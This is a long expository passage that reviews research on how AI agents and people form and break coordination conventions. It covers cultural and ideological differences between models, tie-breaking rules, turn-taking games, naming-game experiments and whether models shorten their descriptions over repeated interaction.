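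Groups may also differ in how they react to a mismatch. Brookings' *Learning to cooperate and a culture of honor* describes an experiment with 122 high-caste and low-caste men in ten villages in Uttar Pradesh, India. The results, together with ethnographic evidence, suggested cultural differences in whether a man sees a loss caused by the other player's choice as an insult. After a mismatch, two players may therefore need to agree on whether it was a mistake before they can try again.

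### What could count as a subculture among models

Copies of one model can follow different conventions if companies use them in different places. Suppose a London office's instructions lead its copies to read 03/04 as the third of April 95% of the time, and a New York office's instructions lead its copies to do so 10% of the time. Two London copies would agree about 90% of the time and two New York copies 82%, but a London copy and a New York copy would agree only 14% of the time.

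Apart from local instructions, models could differ because of the language of the prompt, the mix of texts in their corpora, the cutoff date of those texts, and their post-training. Of these, researchers have studied language most directly.

In *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, Lu, Song and Zhang (2025) gave GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. They found that it expressed closer ties between individuals and groups, and paid more attention to context, when tested in Chinese. The researchers ran the tests 100 times in each language on a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and on ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu (Dolan, 2026, *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*).

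In one task, the models chose a pair of circles to represent a person's relationship with others, such as family members or colleagues, and they chose circles that overlapped more when the question was in Chinese. In another, they judged an argument that cigarettes are healthy because all things made of plants are healthy and cigarettes are made of plants. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the models were more likely to accept it in English than in Chinese. They also gave higher odds in Chinese that two children who fought in kindergarten would become lovers as adults.

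Sun and Wang disputed these findings in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* (2025). They tested eight newer models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and ERNIE 4.5, with 30 to 60 items in each main experiment. Language made little overall difference. Some models responded differently in some tasks, but none did so consistently. Sun and Wang concluded that the original results depended on particular models and task designs.

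Sun and Wang's replication has weaknesses of its own. Lu and colleagues hadn't released their test items, so Sun and Wang had to write new ones. In the experiment on how models explain people's behaviour, they told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person" in both Chinese and English. Lu and colleagues had found that a similar instruction made English answers much more like Chinese ones, so it could have hidden the difference Sun and Wang were looking for. Even so, GPT, ERNIE and Qwen responded differently in the two languages. The disagreement leaves open whether language has a small effect on newer models or a larger one that appears only in certain tasks.

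If Sun and Wang are right, agents serving Chinese-speaking and English-speaking users would have one less reason to differ, which would make coordination easier. But *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* reports contrary evidence from seven open models that answered a political questionnaire in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of each statement. The answers still varied significantly between languages and between model families, so the wording of a single prompt probably doesn't explain all such differences.

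### Differences between developers

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues compared 19 models from companies and organisations in eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in each of the six official UN languages it supported. Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive.

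Both the language and the developer's region affected how favourable models were to political figures. American companies' models used in English were more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese companies' models used in Chinese. The Chinese models were more favourable to many Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from the same country also differed within a single language. In English, Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to people associated with equality, inclusion and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were closer to Grok, and Meta's were closer to Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's and Baidu's differed in how they assessed people who supported either the United States and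 Europe or China and Russia.

Each model rated its own descriptions, so some of these differences could come from how models judge a text rather than how they write one. Buyl and colleagues also couldn't identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. They suggest that a company's choice of training texts and its later fine-tuning may both contribute, so a difference between Gemini and Grok could come from either or both.

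The views a model expresses can change without a change in its pretraining corpus. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* describes moving models toward other ideological positions by adjusting their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. In Hammond and colleagues' traffic experiment, two versions of GPT-3.5 that differed only in their fine-tuning made different coordinating choices.

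Differences in training date have received much less attention as a possible cause of miscoordination. In 2022 the United Nations began using "Türkiye" in English at the country's request. A model whose corpus ends before the change might create a folder called "Turkey", while a newer model looks for "Türkiye". A programmer's agent could also call a function by its old name after developers have renamed it. Searching for current information would help in both cases, but only if the agent treats its convention as possibly out of date.

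None of these studies of language and ideology covers models released in 2026. Newer models may be more alike, or post-training may have made them differ more. The results show that models with overlapping training text can express different views, but are a poor guide to how large the differences are now.

### Different values and different choices

Most of this evidence concerns values that models express when nobody has asked them to coordinate. Gemini and Grok could describe Edward Snowden very differently and still both read 03/04 as 3 April, while two models with identical politics could read the date differently. Most models in Parikh's census named the same flower, and their views on national sovereignty presumably had little effect on that choice.

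Values matter more when they favour one option over another. In Jackson and Xing's game, an agent that favoured equality would choose 30 cents each. An agent that wanted the highest total might choose an unequal division, which pays 70 cents altogether instead of 60. Both choices are reasonable, but if these two agents played each other, neither user would get anything.

Lu and colleagues' test of advertising slogans is closer to a coordination problem than their psychological scales are. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes how GPT chose between two insurance slogans, one promising the customer peace of mind and the other about the family's future. GPT leaned toward the personal slogan in English and the family slogan in Chinese. Two agents running on the same model might therefore disagree on a single slogan for a worldwide campaign if one worked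 in English and the other in Chinese.

But GPT was giving advice and had no partner to match. Models sometimes change their answers when they have to match, as in Ballestero and colleagues' test, where "1" became the most popular number. Two copies might both switch to the slogan they thought was more familiar around the world.

A small change to that test would measure the effect of language directly. Ballestero and colleagues told some models in the city-naming task that their partner was "another person, who is using an identical copy of you", but not what language that person would use. An experimenter could give the same instructions to one copy in Chinese and the other in English, counting a city's Chinese and English names as one answer. If these copies matched less often than copies working in a single language, the difference in language would be causing miscoordination. Telling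 each copy which language its partner was using would then show whether it could adjust.

### Can a model adapt to its partner's convention?

A defender of the argument from culture might say that learning many conventions is an advantage. Jackson and Xing's players seem to have expected strangers to share their habits because they knew no others. A model has learned from both Indian and American writing, so it might predict players from either country better than they predict each other.

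There is some evidence that models can change their behaviour quickly when told which group to imitate. Dolan reports that Lu and colleagues told models, in English, to answer as an average person born and living in China, and that this one phrase moved the answers close to those the models usually gave in Chinese. In Aharon and colleagues' matching games, a prompt describing the culture of Amsterdam or Nottingham raised the average scores.

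A model can imitate a group convincingly and still predict it incorrectly. A researcher named Atari told IT Brief UK that language models get the moral values of the United States, Belgium and Germany mostly right but are systematically wrong about those of Egypt and Turkey. A model that misjudges Egyptians' morals may still know how they write dates, but a corpus that contains many conventions may not describe them all equally well.

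Adapting also causes a problem when both sides do it. Suppose an American user's agent writes a date for a British user's agent. The first agent may adapt by writing the day first, and the second may adapt by reading the month first because the sender is American. If both adapt, the second agent misreads the date, just as it would if neither did.

If the first agent gives way with probability $a$ and the second with probability $b$, the reader understands the date with probability

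$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

| First agent gives way | Second agent gives way | Reader understands |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 10% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 18% |

Two equally adaptable agents cannot do better than 50% this way unless something else determines which one yields. An adaptable agent does much better with a partner that sticks to one convention, which fits the claim in *Coordination and culture* that strict groups can make outsiders conform. So the defender's reply works better for a model dealing with a person who knows only one convention than for two models that both try to accommodate each other.

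Wide knowledge helps more if the agent uses it to avoid the ambiguity. A model that knows 03/04 has two readings can write "3 April 2026", which British and American readers both understand, so neither has to adopt the other's convention. It can do this only when it knows the rival conventions, and Weber and Camerer's new employee would not have learned from any training text that "coffee mugs" meant the picture with the cupboard in the back.

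## When coordination requires different actions

When two cars meet at a narrow passage, one has to go and the other has to wait. Hayler and colleagues describe a 2024 video of two Waymo robotaxis that hesitated at such a passage because each was trying to let the other through. Giving way works well with human drivers, who usually take the opening, but two cars with the same cautious habit can block each other.

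The philosopher Cailin O'Connor (2025) calls these situations complementary coordination games, because the players succeed by choosing different actions that fit together. The dropped phone call is one example. Another is a software project in which four agents should each take a different job instead of all fixing the same bug.

### Why similar tendencies cause failure

Suppose two agents each go with probability $p$, independently of each other. They succeed if exactly one of them goes, which happens with probability

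$$2p(1-p)$$

The chance of success is never more than one half. If both agents go 90% of the time, they succeed only 18% of the time. Two calendar agents that preferred 10:00 over 14:00 just as strongly would match 82% of the time, so a shared preference that helps agents choose the same meeting time hurts them when they need to act differently.

When two agents need to choose different options, they fail whenever they choose the same one. In Ballestero and colleagues' test, when pairs of different models picked freely, they gave the same answer 37% of the time. If two agents chose research topics that way, they would duplicate each other's work about that often.

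Larger groups do worse. If four agents each choose one of four jobs independently and with equal probability, there are 4⁴ = 256 possible combinations. Only 24 of these cover every job, so the agents succeed 9.4% of the time. If all four favour the same job, choosing it 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, their success rate falls to 24 × 0.7 × 0.1³, or 1.7%.

Two agents that each toss a coin to choose between two actions have a 97% chance of choosing different actions within five tries. But if they use no randomness and reason identically from identical information, they will make the same choice every time. Some failures are also hard to undo, as when two agents both pay the same invoice.

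### How people decide who goes first

People usually decide who does what by a difference everyone can see. Drivers entering a British roundabout give way to traffic from the right, shops serve customers in order of arrival, and in some offices the most junior person takes the minutes. Two drivers with identical habits can follow the same rule and act differently because they are in different positions.

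These rules don't cover every case. At a crossroads where drivers give way to the right, four cars that arrive together all have to wait.

O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019) examines how social categories such as gender, race and religion help people solve coordination problems. The LessWrong post *Book Review* gives ballroom dancing as an example. If the convention is that men lead and women follow, couples don't have to negotiate who leads. The opposite convention would work equally well.

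A category helps only when the two people belong to different groups. Suppose people from two equally large groups meet at random. Half of their meetings are between groups, and a convention can settle all of those. If two people from the same group each choose at random, the overall success rate is 75%, compared with 50% without the convention.

### How role cues can fix an unequal division

The same categories can determine who gets more. Suppose two people divide 10 coins, and each demands 4, 5 or 6. If their demands add up to more than 10, neither gets anything. In a population without visible groups, everyone can demand 5 and no coins go to waste. If some people demanded 6 and others 4, a pair who both demanded 6 would get nothing, and a pair who both demanded 4 would leave 2 coins unclaimed.

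Now suppose everyone is visibly Blue or Green. Blues demand 6 from Greens, and Greens demand 4 from Blues. No coins are wasted, and a Green who asks a Blue for 5 gets nothing, so she has a reason to keep demanding 4. This unequal division is as stable as the equal one. *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair* (O'Connor, 2022) describes how fairness stops being the expected outcome once models of cultural evolution include groups.

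Her book also describes a "cultural Red King effect", in which a larger group gains because it adapts more slowly. Members of a small group constantly deal with the large group and soon learn to accommodate it, while members of the large group have less reason to change.

LSE's *If Evolution Favours Fairness, Why Does Inequality Persist?* relates these models to experiments in which car sellers made lower opening offers to men than to women. The models show that convention alone could produce such a gap, but so could prejudice.

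### Cues that agents can use

Suppose two companies' agents, named "cedar" and "maple", lose their connection during a task. One has to reconnect while the other waits. If each tosses a coin, they succeed half the time. If both follow the rule that the agent whose name comes first alphabetically reconnects, "cedar" does so while "maple" waits, and they succeed every time. This works even if both run on the same model.

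Both agents must use the same rule, though. If "maple" thinks the last name in the alphabet should reconnect and the other agent thinks the first should, both will try. If each agent independently adopts the "first name" rule 90% of the time and the "last name" rule otherwise, they use the same rule, and therefore succeed, 82% of the time. With names, the agents can choose different actions by following the same rule, and common training could help them settle on the same one.

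Even agents that agree on a rule can apply it differently. Alphabetical order puts "agent-10" before "agent-9", but numerical order does the reverse. Hayler and colleagues point out that translation can also change the order, since "cat" comes before "dog" in English but "Hund" (dog) comes before "Katze" (cat) in German.

Message order is another possible cue, provided both agents see the same order. If their messages cross, each may think its own came first, so they need a shared server to record the times. Developers can also assign roles directly, but two companies might each name their own agent the leader.

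Private random numbers can lead agents to choose different actions, which a shared coin toss doesn't do by itself because both agents see the same result. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026) describes a method in which each agent generates and shares a string of random bits, and the agents then act in the order of their strings. With ten bits each, two agents would tie once in 1,024 tries on average. The method requires one exchange of messages and an agreed way of ordering the strings.

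Random order is also fairer, because under the alphabetical rule a company could get the better role almost every time by naming its agent "aardvark". Agents that meet repeatedly could take turns instead, as people sometimes do. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes experiments by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two people competed for a larger reward and got nothing if both went for the same reward. Pairs took turns much more often when they could see each other moving toward a reward before committing.

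### Turn-taking and congestion

Early tests of language models used a repeated game called the Battle of the Sexes, in which two players want to choose the same option but each prefers a different one. To coordinate, one player has to give way in each round, and people often take turns. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 did poorly with a partner that alternated. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that coordination improved with "social" prompting, which asks a model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own.

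In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models. By the last rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always matched, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed to. A high match rate doesn't show that the players took turns, because one of them could have given way every time.

Turn-taking can also go wrong when both players start the same way. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), small models played ten rounds of Snowdrift, a game where the best reply to either action is the other one, against copies of themselves. Without messages, both copies of Qwen 2.5 7B switched actions after every round in 583 of 600 pairs, but in 88% of those pairs they chose the same action as each other every round. They averaged 1.5 points per round, when alternating with opposite actions would have earned them 3. Similarity caused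 the collisions, but the models also reasoned badly, since they switched just as regularly in another game where one action was always better.

In a congestion problem, several agents share something that can't serve them all at once. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, had four agents decide in each round whether to request a resource that could serve two. If each agent decided by coin toss, three or more would request the resource in 5 of 16 cases, overloading it 31% of the time. Smaller models overloaded it in 54% of rounds and larger ones in 73%.

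The comparison between larger and smaller models is weak, because personality prompts and other settings also varied between runs. Several of the models, such as GPT-4 Turbo, are old. Other runs, with three agents and capacity for one, give a better idea of what causes overload. Agents with an "optimistic" prompt overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds, and agents with a "cautious" prompt in 25%. The optimistic agents' choices were almost uncorrelated, so the overloads came from each agent making requests about 90% of the time.

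### Separating similarity, missing cues and poor reasoning

Newer models can do much better, at least in pairs. In Sinishaw and colleagues' one-round games, several open models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result, when two copies had to choose different actions. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 out of 1.

Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the failures to identical copies having no player number to break the tie. But they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and GPT-5.6 Luna could hardly have scored so well if nothing had distinguished its copies. Probably only the stronger models used the player numbers or their positions in the payoff table.

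Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested cues and reasoning separately in *Theory of Scene*. Two copies of Qwen3.5-35B had ten steps to collect eight coloured balls without sending messages. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. Some pairs had identical descriptions, while in others one agent was the "leader" and the other the "follower". Some prompts also explained how to divide the balls and use the labels to assign each agent its share. The table shows how often the agents collected all eight balls at temperature 0.

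| | Identical descriptions | Leader and follower |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0% | 0% |
| Instructions for dividing the work | 0.7% | 100% |

The top row covers only the ball task, while the bottom row also includes two similar tasks. Labels didn't help the agents without a rule for using them, and the rule alone helped very little. When the agents had the instructions, calling them "A0" and "A1" was enough for 92.7% success.

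Another experiment shows the effect of similarity between agents. At a temperature of 0.7, labelled agents with ordinary prompts succeeded in 41% of the tasks that required different choices and 97% of those that required the same choice. When one agent saw the options in reverse order, the success rates were 95% and 0%. The change came from the agents no longer favouring the same item, not from better reasoning.

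Pairing models from different developers made little difference. With ordinary prompts, Qwen paired with Google's Gemma-4-26B succeeded in 53% of the tasks that required different choices, compared with 41% for two copies of Qwen and 49% for two copies of Gemma. These two models, at least, were similar enough to fail almost as often as copies did. With the instructions for dividing the work, the mixed pair succeeded every time.

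The instructions also worked when only one agent had them. A Qwen agent with the instructions and another with an ordinary prompt still finished every task that required different choices, but they got nothing in 36% of their steps. An agreed rule matters less when agents can collide several times and still finish the task.

### When separately written programs choose different leaders

Hayler and colleagues tested a version of the Waymo problem in which two agents had to swap ends of a tunnel with room for only one in the middle. Models from five developers wrote programs that controlled both agents, knowing that their programs would have to work with others. The researchers then combined programs, taking one agent's moves from each. The table shows the average number of turns.

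| Model | One program controls both agents | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5.0 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.2 | 5.2 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.3 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.0 | 68.3 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 36.8 | 36.8 | 26.9 |

These agents had an obvious cue, since one started on the left and the other on the right. Most of the programs worked well on their own, so the problem was probably that they used the cue differently. If one program sends the left agent first and another sends the right agent first, pairing them makes both agents go or both wait. Claude's programs had this trouble even with each other, although that result comes from only three pairs. Gemini's programs worked well together but much less well with other developers' programs.

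Models that chose each move during the game did better than programs written beforehand. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast crossed in fewer than 20 turns in every game, and copies of GPT-5.2 did so in 98% of games. The models could respond when a move was blocked, while a program had to include that response in advance.

The researchers also tried telling agents to avoid arbitrary conventions and role assignments. The results were mixed in a task with a fragile bridge, which collapsed if both agents stayed on it for more than one turn in a row. Grok's average score rose from −150 to −16, mainly because the agents became more careful to avoid a collapse, which carried a 1,000-point penalty. But its failure rate, which also counted very slow crossings, rose from 14% to 30%, as agents on the bank waited for each other to go first.

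## Building conventions through repeated interaction

People also make new conventions as they go, often for things that have no settled name. Weber and Camerer's students did this when they started calling a picture of an office "PowerPoint". If agents can also build conventions while working together, differences in what they learned beforehand matter less.

### How two people settle on a name

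Tangrams are figures made from seven simple shapes, and many look only vaguely like a person or an animal. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) used them in *Referring as a collaborative process* to study how people agree on names. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat on opposite sides of a screen, each with the same 12 figures. One student, the director, had to get the other, the matcher, to put her figures in the same order as his. They could talk as much as they liked and did the task six times, with a new order each time.

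One director began by describing a figure as a person ice skating with two arms out in front. By the fourth trial he was calling it "the ice skater". On average, descriptions across all eight pairs shortened in much the same way.

| | First trial | Sixth trial |
|---|---|---|
| Director's words per figure | 41 | 8 |
| Director's turns per figure | 3.7 | About 1 |
| Figures placed after one description and an "okay" | 18% | 84% |
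| Figures for which the matcher asked for more description | 36% | 3% |

In Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's account, the two students work out the name together. The director offers a description, and the matcher either asks for more or accepts it, sometimes just by letting him go on. Once she has accepted "the person ice skating", he can rely on it next time and use fewer words.

Learning to say only enough to rule out the other figures does not fully explain why directors used fewer words. If it did, their descriptions would have shortened as steeply in the sixth trial as in the first, since fewer figures remained after each one was placed. Directors used about 4.6 fewer words for each successive figure in the first trial, but only 0.4 fewer in the sixth.

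Practice doesn't explain the shortening either. *From partners to populations* (Hawkins, Franke and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment in which people repeatedly described the same figures for an imagined partner who would read the descriptions later. Their descriptions didn't get shorter, and some got longer. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs mention a similar result from the 1960s, when Krauss and Weinheimer found that speakers shortened their descriptions only if the listener could talk back.

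### Carrying a name over to strangers

A name that two people have worked out together may mean nothing to a third. When Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the matcher with a newcomer after six rounds, directors went back to long descriptions and then shortened them again. This made sense because a newcomer who hears only "the ice skater" may pick the wrong figure. But a community could not come to share names if its members started from scratch with everyone they met.

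In Hawkins and colleagues' model of how people form conventions, a speaker keeps separate expectations about each partner but treats the partners as samples from one community. A habit seen in one partner could be a personal quirk, but if three partners share it, the next stranger probably has it too.

A simplified version shows how the numbers work. Suppose a speaker has met $n$ partners, and $s$ of them used a certain short name. If she had no idea at the start how common the name was, her estimate that the next stranger will use it is

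$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

It doesn't matter how many times each partner used the name. A speaker who ignored who was talking would count every use separately, and one who never generalised would stay at 50%. If every partner used the name four times, the three speakers would expect the next stranger to use it with these probabilities:

| How the speaker learns | After one partner | After two | After three |
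|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every use | 83% | 90% | 93% |
| Counts each partner once | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| Never generalises | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Hawkins and colleagues tested their model with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Everyone played a tangram game with each of the other three members in turn, typing messages and seeing a coloured avatar that identified the current partner. Descriptions got shorter as people kept playing with the same partner and longer again when the partner changed, but the first description people gave a new partner got shorter with each change. Only the model in which speakers partly generalise from one partner to others predicted all three changes in length. Pairs who weren't playing together also came to use more of the same words.

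### Naming games in human groups

Groups can also settle on a name without conversation. Centola and Baronchelli (2015), in *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, showed online players a picture of a face and paired them at random in each round. Both players typed a name for the face, then each earned 50 cents if the names matched or lost 25 cents if they didn't. Afterward, they saw what their partner had typed. Players didn't know how big the group was or who their partner was, and they got no reward for agreement across the group.

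In groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, more than 60% of players were using the same name by round 12, and all of them were by round 22. A group of 96 took about as long. When each player could meet only four neighbours, the most popular name reached only a third of the players on average, and pairs never matched more than 75% of the time.

Early success seems to have held these groups back. In some, half the pairs were matching by round 4 because the same neighbours kept meeting. Each neighbourhood then had a name that worked locally and little reason to give it up.

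The players had no focal point and reached agreement through interaction. Their common culture apparently had little influence on which name won. In every trial where they could type anything, they came up with more names than there were players. Centola and Baronchelli also ran a version in which players chose from ten names, listed in a different random order for each person, with the same results.

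### Naming games with language models

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, adapted this game for language-model agents. A single interaction works like this:

1. The software picks two of 24 agents at random.
2. Each agent receives the rules, a list of ten letters in random order, and a record of its last five interactions. The record gives its own choice, its partner's choice, whether they matched, and the points it earned.
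3. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
4. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. The software updates their records.

Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents settled on a single letter by round 15, counting rounds for the whole population, even though the prompt didn't mention a group. Llama 2 agents took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement. Rewards may not be necessary, since GPT-4o agents in *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) agreed without any.

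How agents respond to earlier interactions explains much of this. In a test of Llama 3.1 with only two letters, an agent that had just matched its partner kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that had just failed switched 97.3% of the time. *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, 2026) compared two explanations for the choices of Gemini 2.0 Flash agents in a similar game. The choices fitted a rule that predicts the partner's choice from partners' recent choices better than a rule that repeats whatever has earned the most points. This is closer to a convention in Lewis's sense than two models both answering "10:00" from habit, because each agent's choice depends on what others have done.

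Agents reaching a shared convention through repeated interaction is weak evidence for the argument from culture, because programs with no training text can do the same. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) describes the standard version of such a program, in which each agent keeps a list of words. A speaker says one of its words at random, or invents one if it has none. If the hearer has that word too, both delete all their others. If not, the hearer adds it. Repeating this is enough for the whole population to settle on one word.

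Shared training may still help agents form conventions faster. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested 12 models, and those that reached agreement did so 2 to 28 times faster than the simple programs. Two of the models formed no convention.

### Biases and committed minorities

Training also influences which name a population adopts. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, the population always settled on "A" because most agents picked it before they had interacted with others, which makes it an ordinary focal point. Flint Ashery and colleagues also found a bias that appeared only after agents had interacted.

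Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M picked M 50.8% of the time on their first turn, which is indistinguishable from chance, but at least 56% of the time by the third turn. The agents reacted differently to mirror-image histories. An agent that had tried M, then Q, and failed both times went back to M in 85% of cases, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Small differences like this accumulated as agents met, until M was more likely to win, a bias that a developer testing one agent at a time with no history would have missed.

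The favoured letters varied between models, and so did the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention. The researchers started populations in full agreement on one of two letters, then added committed agents that always chose the other. With Llama 3, a committed group of 2%, or one agent in a population of 48, could be enough, while with Llama 2 it could take 67%. Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weaker letter without any committed agents.

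In experiments with people, a committed minority of about 25% was enough to overturn a group's convention. Of the seven models with a measurable threshold in the 2026 benchmark, two tipped at 20% and five needed 30% or more, so none fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. If one company's agents refuse to adapt, they might therefore impose their convention on everyone else's agents or have no effect, depending on which models the others use.

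### No mixed populations

For agents from different companies, the main gap in this evidence is that Flint Ashery and colleagues built every population from copies of one model. They left mixed populations to future work. Two years later, *Indirect tipping* (2026) again built each population from a single model.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert gave two other models the histories behind 240 decisions that Gemini 2.0 Flash agents made early in their games, when several letters were still in use. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94.2%, compared with 10% by chance.

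Three companies' models therefore learned from their partners in nearly the same way. A mixed population of these models would probably agree, at least on letters that none of them strongly prefers. It is harder to guess which letter the population would choose or how easily a minority could overturn that choice, because those results differed so much between models.

### Whether models shorten their descriptions

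Picking a letter from a list is much simpler than finding a name for a tangram. In *Talk Less, Interact Better*, Hua and Artzi (2024) gave five models a task more like Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's. A model described one of four similar images, and GPT-4 had to identify it. Each image came up six times, and the full conversation stayed in the prompt.

Unlike people, none of the models became more efficient as the game went on. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote increasingly long descriptions, while two open models mostly repeated themselves. The three stronger models shortened their messages when told to, but they kept introducing new words, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. They settled on stable short names only after the researchers also told them to reuse words from their earlier messages. As a listener, GPT-4 improved much as people do, following its partner's shorthand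 as it developed.

Those models are now old, but *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (Hua, Wang and Artzi, 2025) reports the same problem in Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, using a word game without images. The researchers then trained two smaller models, Gemma and Llama, on passages from 2,000 television scripts in which a character mentions something at length and later refers to it more briefly. They trained the models to prefer the brief form only for repeat mentions. Over six repetitions, the trained Gemma model cut its messages from 42.1 characters to 31.0, and the Llama model from 48.4 to 41.6.

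People shortened their descriptions to 17.3 characters, but that figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing theirs, apparently because they thought the instructions required it. Even people don't reliably develop short names if they misunderstand the task.

Pretraining corpora might well contain television dialogue. The models had probably learned from many conversations in which people shorten names, yet they didn't shorten names themselves until they were post-trained to. This supports the distinction between having records of people building conventions and being disposed to build one with a partner.

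### Training with a cost for long messages

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used simulated games between a speaker model and a listener model instead of human conversations. On each turn the speaker produced four descriptions, and training favoured the shortest one that the listener understood. As the two models built up a history, the listener began to understand shorter messages, so training came to favour them, even though the method never required the speaker to be briefer than last time.

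The trained model then played with people. Over a game with photographs, its messages became 41% shorter while its success rate rose by about 15%. With tangrams, its messages became 29% shorter and its success rate rose by 27%. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer over the game, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand.

Speaking takes effort, so people have a reason to shorten their descriptions. A model that answers in a fixed format for a fixed reward has no such reason unless its training or task provides one.

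### GPT-5 and the tangrams

A stronger model, GPT-5, did well at identifying tangram figures without developing short names for them. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 human pairs. The agents identified the right figure in 95% of rounds, and people did so in 99.8%.

By late in the session, people used about 30% as many content words as they had at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. The agents' messages averaged 59 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 7 for people. One human pair called a figure "the batman", while an agent wrote "lime-green three-pronged crown sitting on a wide, low rectangle with a notch".

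Wang and colleagues then paired descriptions of the same figure by players who had never met. Human partners often used the same words, but human strangers rarely did. For GPT-5, 98% of turns contained shared wording whether or not the agents had played together, because they already had a common vocabulary and didn't need to negotiate one.

This seems to support the argument from culture, since training gave the agents common ground that people build through conversation. But the agents were all copies of GPT-5, so they shared post-training as well as pretraining. A model from another company might call the crown a castle. The overlap was also so close to 100% that real partners could hardly do better than strangers, so the measure could have missed some adaptation.

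The experiment has two other limitations. First, a session ended whenever an agent leaked a figure's hidden label, so each figure came up only 1.7 times per session on average, compared with 3.9 for people. People had already shortened their descriptions by the second mention, though, while the agents barely had. Second, GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and newer models may behave differently.

### Ability and opportunity

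In the naming games, models negotiate conventions as they interact, much as people do. This contradicts the objection that the analogy fails because only people do so, though the description tasks partly support that objection. Separating what a model can do from what its situation allows helps explain the difference.

| | People with tangrams | Models in naming games | GPT-5 with tangrams |
|---|---|---|---|
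| Memory within the task | Yes | Last few interactions | Whole session |
| Memory for later tasks | Yes | None provided | None provided |
| Can exchange messages | Yes | No, only see choices | Yes |
| Plays the same partner throughout | Yes | No | Yes |
| Builds new names with others | Yes | Yes | Little sign of it |

GPT-5 had more opportunity to build conventions than the naming-game agents did, but it built fewer. The most likely reason is that it didn't need them. An agent choosing among ten arbitrary letters has to adapt to its partners to succeed reliably, but a good enough description works every time, including the first. So the objection is too strong if it means that models can't form conventions. They can when a task requires them, and training can make them do so when the only benefit is efficiency.

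Agents' opportunity to build conventions depends mostly on how developers set them up. Within a task, an agent needs some record of what has happened, but a longer record isn't always better. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert arranged 16 agents in networks where each had three neighbours. In the networks without tight clusters, agents ended up matching 99.6% of the time when they remembered two interactions, but 85.2% when they remembered ten. With the longer records, letters that an agent's neighbours had already dropped still influenced its choices.

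Memory across tasks is harder to provide. A language model doesn't normally learn from its conversations after training, so an agent can carry a name into a new task only if its software saves a note and supplies it later. Both agents need the note. Suppose two calendar agents agree to call a monthly budget meeting "the review", and each independently keeps its note with probability 0.9. Both remember the name 81% of the time. In 18% of cases only one does, and it may use a name its partner no longer understands.

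The naming games show that agents can build a simple convention without sending messages if they can see what their partners chose. Two agents that enter meeting times in separate calendars may not see each other's choices until a user complains. Some large groups of agents do have message channels. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, reported in August 2026 that many OpenAI agents had used a common message board.

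Repeated contact helps only if an agent can tell its partners apart. The people in Hawkins and colleagues' experiment saw an avatar for each partner, so they could call the same thing by different names with different partners. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents had records that listed each partner's choice but not who the partner was. Agents that linked separate parts of a network did worse than the others, probably because their neighbours used different letters and they could not tell which neighbour they were facing. Adding the partner's name to each entry might solve this and would be easy to test.

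Outside the laboratory, a partner's name can also mislead, because a company may replace the model behind its agent without renaming the agent. If the new model doesn't have the old one's notes, the other agent will keep using a shorthand that its partner has never seen.

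## Noticing and repairing misunderstanding

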